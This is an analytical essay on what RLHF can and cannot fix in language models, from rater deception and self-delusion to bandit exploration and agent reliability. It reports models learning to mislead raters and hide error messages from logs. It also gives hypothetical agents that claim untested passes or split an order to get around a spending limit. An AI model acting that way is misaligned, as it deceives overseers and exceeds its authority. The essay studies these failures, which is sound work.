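Sycophancy depends on what the user already believes, but raters may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this more common. Models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs, and people had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

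| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The tuned models invented more convincing evidence for their wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one case, the tuned model's program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

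Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward models for the story questions were not given the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. The language model received passages cut to fewer than 500 tokens, from stories that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so training could teach the model to be persuasive but not to be correct.

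Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories, using the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text made most of the difference. They didn't repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, the reward came from the two easiest unit tests for each problem, not from a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate how their judges checked programs.

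The original experiment is therefore best read as a case where nothing in the training could distinguish right answers from convincing ones. This can also happen in real tasks, such as when a rater has a minute to judge a legal argument. But the rerun is evidence that a reward learned from people's preferences can also make a model more accurate, as long as both models have access to the facts the answer depends on.

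### How deep the learned norms go

Raters cannot see some faults even when they have all the facts about a conversation. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models about the writers. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

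Training on human feedback had improved what models said about Black people when asked directly, but it left the prejudice against the dialect largely in place and made it worse in some comparisons. This is roughly what one would expect, because raters compare two answers to the same prompt, while this bias is a difference between answers to different prompts. If a model suggests that one writer become a cook and another a professor, neither suggestion is offensive, and a rater who sees only one of the conversations has no reason to mark it down. The finding is weaker evidence about the effect of RLHF alone, because the models with and without human feedback also differed in other ways.

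Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that the norms models learn from preference tuning are shallow in a more general sense. Developers mostly aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These can conflict, and a person who notices a conflict can stop and think about which norm matters more. According to Millière, preference tuning doesn't give a model this capacity. It strengthens dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt, so a model has no reliable way to settle a conflict that its training didn't cover. He draws on research in moral psychology for the contrast with people, and thinks that training models to reason at length has not solved the problem.

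Ratings can fail to distinguish a model that weighs norms from one that reacts to certain words, as with the warnings about medicine. But a model trained on ratings may still weigh norms. If raters consistently prefer answers that balance honesty against harm in the right way, working out that balance is one way to score well, and it may be the easiest way when the prompts are varied enough. People also handle most everyday conflicts between norms by habit, so the difference may be one of degree.

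One way to test whether a model has learned only surface reactions is to change a fact that should alter its advice and leave the rest of the prompt the same. Suppose the woman has $4 million instead of $40,000. Putting $40,000 into the restaurant is now a gamble she can afford, so a warning about losing her savings would be misplaced, and discussing the odds would be more helpful. A model that reacts only to a worried tone and the word "invest" would give her the same warning in both cases. If a model's advice changed with her savings, and kept changing sensibly across many such pairs that were unlike its training prompts, that would be evidence that it had learned more than surface reactions.

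## The difference between predicting an expert and acting as one

The second claim, that RLHF leaves in place the limits a text predictor has when it makes decisions with real effects, depends on what those limits are. Researchers at DeepMind gave the most precise account, showing that a model can predict an expert perfectly and still draw false conclusions when it acts in the expert's place. Later work described a related failure and argued that training a model further on its own actions removes both. That argument is the strongest objection to the second claim, because RLHF also trains a model on its own outputs.

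### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, consider a model trained on records of an expert at work, in which the expert's actions alternate with observations of what followed. A developer could try to turn this model into an agent by having it predict the expert's next action and then carrying that action out. Ortega and colleagues argue that this fails in general:

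1. The expert chose each action using information that the records leave out.
2. In the records, an action is therefore evidence about the missing information, and a good predictor uses it.
3. When the model produces an action itself, it doesn't have that information, so its action is not evidence of anything hidden.
4. The model still computes its next prediction from the sequence so far in the same way, whoever produced the sequence.

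The model will therefore draw conclusions about the world from its own choices, an error called self-delusion. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions of the expert are already correct.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and a the number of the box the expert opens.

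Someone who sees the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

The 1 is the expert's chance of opening box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the expert's chance of opening it when the prize is in box 2. The observer can be certain of a prize and will always be right.

Now the model takes the expert's place, but it has no information about where the prize is. Experts in the records opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. This choice becomes part of the sequence, and the model calculates its next prediction as before. It predicts a prize with probability 1, but the true chance is ½.

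The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which means that the model set the value of a itself. The model would have picked box 1 half the time wherever the prize was, so ½ replaces both the 1 and the 0:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ · ½) / (½ · ½ + ½ · ½) = ½

The probability of a prize is then 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½.

The delusion does harm only after the first pick, since nobody could do better than chance on that pick. If the prize is worth $10, and the model may pay to look inside its box and switch before the choice becomes final, looking is worth $5, but a model that is already certain its box holds the prize would pay nothing to look.

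The model can't tell from the records which calculation is right. Suppose a host waited for each choice and then always put the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same, but the model's certainty would be justified. To tell the two situations apart, the model has to know whether the location of the prize influenced the choice or the choice influenced the location.

Language models can make the same mistake with facts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the answer, the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author and add further claims that fit.

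### Five slot machines

One might expect experience to correct a false belief, but self-delusion can outweigh experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines ("arms") with different chances of paying out. The best of their five arms pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model of this expert then plays 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best. These are the number of times it pulled the best arm in the last ten rounds of each run:

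| How the model treats its own past choices | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like an expert's | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| As interventions | 9 | 8 | 8 |

In the first run with the wrong calculation, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it rarely paid.

The probabilities explain why the model kept pulling arm 3 after losses. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm (60% against 10%), so each pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by six. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is best (25% against 75%), so it divides the odds by three. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds that arm 3 is best. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the pull itself doesn't change the odds, and each loss divides them by three.

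If the arms had paid 95% and 5% of the time, a loss would have divided the odds by 19, more than enough to cancel the six. So whether the model recovers depends on how reliable the expert and the feedback are. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) varied both in a similar five-armed game, with 100 trials of 2,000 rounds each. A learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's matched the expert in some settings. In others, it repeated its first arm forever and was right one time in five. A tiny change in the reliability of either the expert or the feedback could switch it between these outcomes. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

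Swamy and colleagues connect this to an older problem in self-driving cars. Engineers trained driving programs on human driving, with the car's recent actions as an input, and repeatedly found that the programs kept doing whatever they had just done, such as braking.

### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion can arise only when a fact hidden from the model influenced the expert. If the boxes had glass lids, the model would see the prize and learn nothing more from its own choice, so both calculations would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains, because the observations contain nearly everything the expert used. Translation is plausibly one of these, since the source text contains most of what a translator needs, but naming a paper's author from its title is not, because the expert used knowledge that isn't in the title.

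Training with an expert can also remove the error. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the agent predicts the expert's action and then chooses its own. An expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done in the same position, and training penalises the agent by −log of the probability it gave to that action. The game then continues from the agent's choice. Over many games, the agent's choices have no connection to the hidden facts, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about those facts.

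Recorded demonstrations can't replace this expert. If the agent picks arm 2 where the record has arm 4, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with arm 2 doesn't show this either, because the best arm may have been different when that record was made. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded demonstrations. A contractor who names a paper's author in an answer knew the name or looked it up. If the model never learned the name in pretraining, imitating such answers trains it to state names without grounds. So the first stage of ordinary post-training can add to self-delusion, and any repair has to come from a later stage.

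Chat assistants have one advantage over the model in the argument, because markers in their input separate what the assistant wrote from what the user wrote. A network could therefore learn to treat the two differently. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its intervened version as entirely different symbols, which the markers make possible. But even with the markers, a model still has to learn through training that its own words are weaker evidence.

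### Expecting a weaker player to finish the game

In the second failure, the model draws a false conclusion about the player instead of the prize. Douglas and colleagues call it predictor-policy incoherence (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). A model trained on many players learns that a player's moves reveal how good that player is. When the model plays, it chooses each move as if a player from its training data were going to make the rest.

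In their three-cards game, a player puts down a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other two cards are. Every other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds.

Suppose that the training data come from players who choose at random. To get good play out of the model, a developer conditions it on winning, by starting the sequence with a token that marks a won game. The model then predicts what winners do. Among random players, the chance of starting with a diamond and winning is ½ · ¼ = ⅛, since both later cards also have to be diamonds. The chance of starting with a heart and winning is ½ · ½ = ¼. So the share of winners who started with a diamond is

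P(diamond first | win) = ⅛ / (⅛ + ¼) = ⅓

The model starts with a diamond, the best first card, only a third of the time, less often than the random players did. When it does start with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner in the data who started that way did so. Starting with a diamond would therefore win this model every game, but it mostly avoids doing so because diamonds usually went badly for players who couldn't follow them up.

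The model's prediction about winners is exactly right, so this isn't a failure to fit the data either. Conditioning on winning raises the chance of a win from ⅜ for a random player to ⅔, but the model could win every time.

### Retraining on the model's own games

A developer can let the model play, keep the games it wins, and train it on those. All of the games that start with a diamond survive this filter, and half of those that start with a heart do. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of a diamond:

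| Rounds of retraining | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In general, a round changes the probability π(a | s) of an action a in a situation s to

π(a | s) · P(win | s, a) / P(win | s)

where both chances of winning assume that the current model plays the remaining moves. Douglas and colleagues prove that if a developer repeats this step without end, the model converges to an optimal policy.

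The proof assumes a game with finitely many situations, actions and rounds, where the model's input includes everything relevant about the current situation. Whether the game is won or lost depends only on how it ends. The starting model has to give every action some probability, and each retraining has to reproduce the distribution of winning games exactly, which would take unlimited data. With real data, retraining can't reinforce a good opening that the model never plays. Progress can also be slow. If two moves win 75% and 70% of the time, going from an even split to 99% for the better one takes 67 rounds of retraining.

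Retraining removes self-delusion more quickly. If the model picks boxes at random and someone opens them, half of its picks contain a frog. After one round of retraining on those records, the model correctly learns that its own picks lead to a prize half the time. No expert has to take part, and nobody has to tell the model where the prize was. But the arrangement of the boxes has to vary independently of the model's choice, and the records have to include the failures and what was really inside the boxes. If the developer kept only the successful games, as in the three-cards example, every record would again show a pick followed by a prize, and the delusion would return.

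Douglas and colleagues tested both repairs on small networks trained from scratch. In their padlock game, a player flips one switch at a time until 15 switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five are random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so a model trained on their games predicts that the lock will open as soon as it has flipped the last switches, even though its settings for the random digits are guesses. They measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true probabilities.

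| Model | Delusion | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then retrained on its own games, with failures marked | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

For comparison, a model that assigned a probability of 1 to something with a true chance of one in four would score 1.39. Retraining removed most of the delusion, but the model opened hardly any more locks than before. The last row shows that imitating experts is still worthwhile, because the model learned the game and the ten fixed digits from them and then needed only a little practice to correct its predictions.

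In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. When it moved first, it scored 0.71 on average, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83. However, the study's direct measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a fall only in the limit, but it leaves open whether the model improved by becoming more coherent or just by getting more practice.

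### Whether RLHF does the same job

Douglas and colleagues include RLHF among the methods that train a model on its own outputs, and suggest that such methods may improve capabilities partly by removing these two failures. If they are right, the second claim is wrong about two of the clearest limits of a text predictor. They didn't test this on language models, and they leave the effect of RLHF and DPO on incoherence to later work.

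RLHF meets one of the conditions. The model writes the answers itself, so its choices don't depend on facts it doesn't have. But the training signal comes from a model that predicts raters' judgments, and the raters may not have checked whether the answers are correct.

In the three-cards game, RLHF can improve a player using only the opinions of raters who know the rules, without anyone playing for money. Suppose raters judge complete games, and the reward for each sequence of cards is the logarithm of its chance of winning. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each sequence's old probability by exp(r/β), which here is the chance of winning raised to the power 1/β. With β = ¼, RLHF turns a random player into one that starts with a diamond four times in five, the same result as three rounds of retraining.

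The result changes if raters score the first card on its own, because they have to imagine how the game continues. If they imagine an average player, they will value a diamond at ¼ and a heart at ½, and RLHF will teach the model to start with hearts. Raters who judge a long task one step at a time could likewise teach a model to avoid plans it can finish.

Self-delusion is harder to repair this way, because the rater may not know the hidden fact either. Suppose an agent has picked a box but hasn't looked inside. It can announce that it has found a prize or say that it doesn't know yet. Before tuning, it announces a prize 90% of the time. Every scorer gives a 0 for saying that it doesn't know, and β is 0.1.

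| Scorer | Average score for announcing a prize | Announcements after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sees inside the box, gives +1 for right and −2 for wrong | ½ · 1 + ½ · (−2) = −0.5 | 6% |
| Can't see inside, gives +1 for a confident answer | +1 | over 99.99% |
| Can't see inside, but knows that half of such announcements are wrong and scores them accordingly | −0.5 | 6% |

The first scorer teaches the agent to stop treating its own pick as evidence. It does roughly the job of the expert in counterfactual teaching, except that it judges the agent's words instead of supplying a better action. The second scorer rewards the delusion and makes it almost universal. Training uses the same algorithm on the same agent's outputs with both scorers, so training an agent on its own outputs can't by itself repair the failure.

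The third scorer shows that the condition can be met without access to the outcome. A rater can mark down a claim if the transcript shows that the agent never checked it and the rater knows how unreliable unchecked claims are. This is often possible with language models. For example, if an assistant reports that all tests passed but the log contains no test run, the rater can object without knowing the code.

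Comparisons between answers can lose part of this signal. Suppose the rater sees inside the box and always picks the better of two answers, but the reward model gets only the text. The rater will prefer the announcement in the half of cases where it is right and "I don't know" in the other half, so the reward model learns to score both answers equally, and the agent keeps announcing a prize 90% of the time. A comparison records which answer was better but not by how much, so it loses the double penalty for being wrong, which a numerical score for each answer would keep.

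*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs two programs and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the agent learns to hide errors. In a simulation, the agent switched to hiding errors at exactly the level of trust that the theory predicted.

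Lang and colleagues also prove that, when raters have a fixed, partial view, RLHF can go wrong in two general ways. If RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy would satisfy RLHF, then compared with an optimal policy, the favoured one must lead raters to overestimate its results more, give up real results to stop raters from underestimating them, or both. They also prove that raters who can see everything, and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, provide enough information to identify the best policy. These results support both halves of the box example.

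A developer can account for what raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues built a simulated rater's beliefs into the training, the agent found the best policy in three of four test cases, one of them by luck. The method requires knowing what raters believe about the parts they can't see, and sometimes even that knowledge isn't enough. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can show that the rater would object to the hiding.

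### What tuned models do with their own words

Chat models can become more confident just from seeing an answer they gave earlier, which suggests that ordinary post-training has not removed these failures. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this by asking Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then asking again. When the first answer was hidden and the model got no advice, its confidence the second time was almost exactly what it should have been. When the first answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had learned nothing new. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their answers more when they could see them.

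This resembles self-delusion, but it may instead come from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers. The effect vanished when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model, whereas a system that treated its own words like anyone else's would have gained confidence in both cases. These models distinguish their own answers from those of others and give their own extra weight. Either way, tuning had not stopped the models from treating their own choices as evidence.

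*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found a similar effect with mistakes. The researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history made them worse too.

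A text predictor would behave this way if it treated the errors as evidence about who was writing. Suppose that 5% of writers are careless and make a mistake on 30% of steps, while the rest do so on 1%. At the start, the predicted chance of a mistake on each step is about 2%. After a single mistake, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 61%, and the predicted error rate to 19%. This inference is sensible when the writer is a stranger, but if a model applies it to its own mistake and continues as such a writer would, its error rate rises to match the prediction.

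Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, an October 2026 study of similar tasks, still describes the effect as independent of scale and removed by thinking. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing a text towards succeeding at a task, which would fit the retraining argument. Or the models may have attended less to earlier turns, because the software deletes their old reasoning and they work out each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models that don't think first, which favours the second explanation. Under either explanation, the result isn't evidence that human ratings remove the effect.

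The second claim is therefore too strong for RLHF in general. RLHF can teach a model to start plans that need several good moves, if raters judge complete attempts by how likely they are to succeed. It can also stop a model from presenting its own guess as a finding, if the scores reflect how often such guesses are right. The claim holds when the scorer has no more knowledge than the model and rewards confidence, and RLHF can then make the failure worse.

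Even a well-informed scorer mainly changes what the model does when it lacks a fact. The agent can learn to say that it doesn't know, or to look before it answers, but it can't learn from past boxes where the next prize is. Retraining with real outcomes couldn't give the padlock model the five random digits either.

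## Decisions with consequences outside the conversation

RLHF can correct a text predictor's mistakes only as far as the scorer can recognise them, and they are hardest to recognise when a decision's effects appear after the rating. Suppose a bicycle shop lets an AI agent do its purchasing. The job requires four things that answering a question usually doesn't.

| Demand | In the shop | What ratings can supply | What else can supply it |
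|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from consequences | 25 of last spring's 40 helmets didn't sell, so order fewer | A habit of looking up old sales | Sales records in memory, or training on actual profits |
| Exploring | Try a supplier who may be cheaper | Approval for plans that include a trial order | A rule that forces trials, or a reward for finding things out |
| Staying reliable over many steps | Get all 30 lines of an order right | Lower scores for errors that raters notice | Software that checks each line, or a reward for correct orders |
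| Keeping to norms while acting | Stay within the budget, even for a bargain | Higher scores for respecting the limit | A payment system that blocks larger orders |

### Learning from consequences

A rater can see whether an agent's order for helmets looks sensible, but the rating comes before anyone knows how many will sell. For the agent to learn from the sales later, a developer could use the profits as a reward to update the model's weights, which is training on environment feedback, or software could add the sales figures to the model's input without changing the weights. If the weights are fixed, the agent can learn from the sales only through its input.

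Researchers often test this second kind of learning with bandits, the rows of slot machines from the self-delusion experiments. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) described a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons to Google's Gemma 2 models. Each button gave a reward that varied randomly around that button's average. For each of the 50 presses, the model received a record of its earlier presses and their rewards, reasoned in writing, and chose a button.

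Schmied and colleagues tested whether the models used the payments or just copied the pattern of presses by writing histories in which one button appeared up to 100 extra times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, then chose the most frequent button up to 96% of the time, even if it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. They attribute this tendency to pretraining, which makes sense because a repeated word in a text is likely to appear again.

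The names of the options can also distort what a model learns from results. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, trace this to links between words and rewards that models pick up in pretraining. In the shop, an agent with this bias might order more from "Premium Cycles" than from "Supplier 4" even though their records are identical. They also found that models explore much more when rewards are negative than when equivalent rewards are positive. Payments of −5 and −3 differ by as much as payments of 5 and 7, so the models are reacting to the minus signs.

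They call such biases unavoidable, which seems too strong. A developer can give the options neutral names, and training on environment feedback cut the small Gemma model's copying from 70% of choices to 35% when the history contained few repetitions, though copying stayed frequent when it contained many.

Larger models seem to be better at using results than at collecting them. Without further training, the 27B model scored close to a standard bandit algorithm when software made it press every button once at the start.

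### Exploring

That algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payment so far + √(2 · log t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has pressed the button being scored. Suppose the green button has given an average reward of 0.5 over 20 presses and the blue one 0.4 over two. Green scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06 and blue scores 0.4 + 1.76 = 2.16, so UCB presses blue. Two presses give only a rough estimate of blue's average, so another would be informative. A greedy player would press green because its average is higher.

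The Gemma models were mostly greedy. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them in 50 presses, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. If the buttons a model tries are unrelated to their value, even the larger models never press the best button in about 35% of games.

Schmied and colleagues then told the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still took the greedy action 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the best action only 21% of the time. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

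The greedy action in this test was the highest-scoring button among those the model had already tried. It can differ from the best action only when the best action is an untried button, so most of the gap comes from the model not pressing new buttons. The model could work out that it should try a new button and still not press one.

The researchers next trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The algorithm resembled the one used in RLHF, including the KL penalty, but the reward came from the buttons instead of a model of raters' opinions. After training, both models earned closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The 2B model now tried about half of the ten buttons. An extra reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised this to 70%.

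In tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the situation, the same kind of training raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. The model also learned to draw against a strong search program that had beaten it almost every time. It played this well only when its prompt listed the legal moves.

Supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by UCB also worked, producing a model that did about as well as UCB. This shows that a text predictor can explore, because the model was still only predicting what an expert would do next. Copying UCB also doesn't lead to self-delusion, because UCB bases its choices entirely on the visible history.

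Human ratings could also teach exploration, but only if raters value it. Suppose a trial order from a new supplier costs the shop an extra $50, and there is a 20% chance that the supplier will save it $100 in each of the next 11 months. The trial is worth 0.2 · $1,100 − $50 = $170 on average. After the first month, though, the only visible result is the extra $50 spent. Raters who compared the two orders then would prefer the usual supplier every time, and RLHF would train the agent never to try anyone else.

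Rewarding success at a task can similarly discourage exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into simulated households, science labs and crafting games with no task and 100 steps to look around. They listed facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as which rooms exist and which drawers open, and scored each agent by the share it found. Agents trained with RLVR to complete tasks kept returning to familiar places or stopped early.

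Ye and colleagues then alternated two kinds of training, one that rewarded finished tasks and one that rewarded exploration. This made the agents explore more widely and succeed more at later tasks. The method requires someone to list in advance what is worth discovering, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but hard in a market where nobody knows which supplier is good.

Exploration can also come from outside the language model. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes language models as inefficient explorers and instead uses a "scout", a much smaller network that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simplified version of the environment. The scout can play many more games with the same compute. If such a system explores well, neither pretraining nor RLHF is the cause.

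Training that rewards a model when any of k attempts succeeds encourages variety. However, *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that this training, like ordinary RLVR, still needs at least one success to learn from.

### Whether the gap remains in newer models

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the knowing-doing test with three buttons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and PaperGuide-7B, a model built to read research papers. Both models have about 7 billion parameters.

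| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PaperGuide-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning identified the right button | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Model then pressed it | 41.6% | 50.3% |

A model that ignored its reasoning and pressed one of three buttons at random would be right 33% of the time, so Qwen's reasoning seems to have had little effect on its choices. The paper instead presents the second row as a narrower knowing-doing gap. Both models also rarely reasoned correctly, which was a bigger problem than failing to act on correct reasoning.

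In a later study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap inside a network. They had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid in which it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes on the model's internal states to estimate where it represented itself as being, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by not taking the best action given its estimated beliefs.

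Suppose an agent thinks the key is on the left with 70% probability and on the right with 30%. Moving towards the key scores 1 and moving away scores 0, so going left scores 0.7 on average and going right scores 0.3. If the agent goes right, its belief-action gap is 0.4. Knowing for certain where the key was would raise the best average score from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 0.3. The 0.4 measures the agent's failure to act on its belief, and the 0.3 measures the effect of its lack of information.

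Written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268 over 3,194 decisions. In three cases the researchers describe in detail, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The reasoning does affect the choice, because when the researchers pasted in reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the pasted text.

These results suggest that a newer model can still fail to act on information it has, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model was trying to do. The study also tests one finished model, so we can't tell from it whether training on human ratings widened or narrowed the gap.

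### Staying reliable over many steps

Errors that raters rarely see can still cause many long tasks to fail. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one step in 1,000, raters who judge single steps will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time, but a task of 500 such steps will go wrong about 39% of the time. Raters could judge the whole task instead, but each rating would cost much more. A program can do this cheaply if the final result can be checked automatically.

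METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

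A 50% success rate is too low for most purchasing departments. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 9 hours, and 99% of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes.

The horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems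 and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

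The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the index's 230 private test projects, that would be a rise from about 6 successes to about 95. Systems built on text predictors can therefore do a good deal of paid work, and any version of the second claim that rules this out is false.

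The index covers only some of the four demands. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. A new catalogue for the bicycle shop could count as a success even if it sold no bicycles. So the index tests whether an agent can complete a long project acceptably, but it hardly tests what the agent could learn from the consequences.

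Results on everyday work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's in-house data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very rough, since Naam is an investor and the comparison involves different kinds of tasks, but they are consistent with Hong's result.

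A high score on single tries can also hide poor consistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on one try. If it always fails on the same 3%, it will answer 97% correctly on all five of five tries, but if it fails on a random 3% each time, it will do so for only 86%. Real models are probably somewhere in between, so a developer can't make an agent safe just by listing the questions it gets wrong and keeping it away from them.

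### Keeping to norms while acting

Suppose the shop's agent may spend up to $5,000 without asking and finds discounted tyres for $5,400. It splits the purchase into two orders of $2,700 and reports that it bought tyres at a 30% discount. A rater who reads only the report will probably rate the work highly.

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, a philosophical essay on language-model agents, Lazar (2024) explains why human ratings may work less well for training models that act in the world. When a model only writes text, raters judge exactly the behaviour that training is supposed to shape. An agent also takes actions, and Lazar sees no guarantee that the method will work as well when raters don't judge the behaviour so directly. Mistakes are also more serious when the model is acting, and other researchers had already shown that further fine-tuning could easily remove a model's learned restraint.

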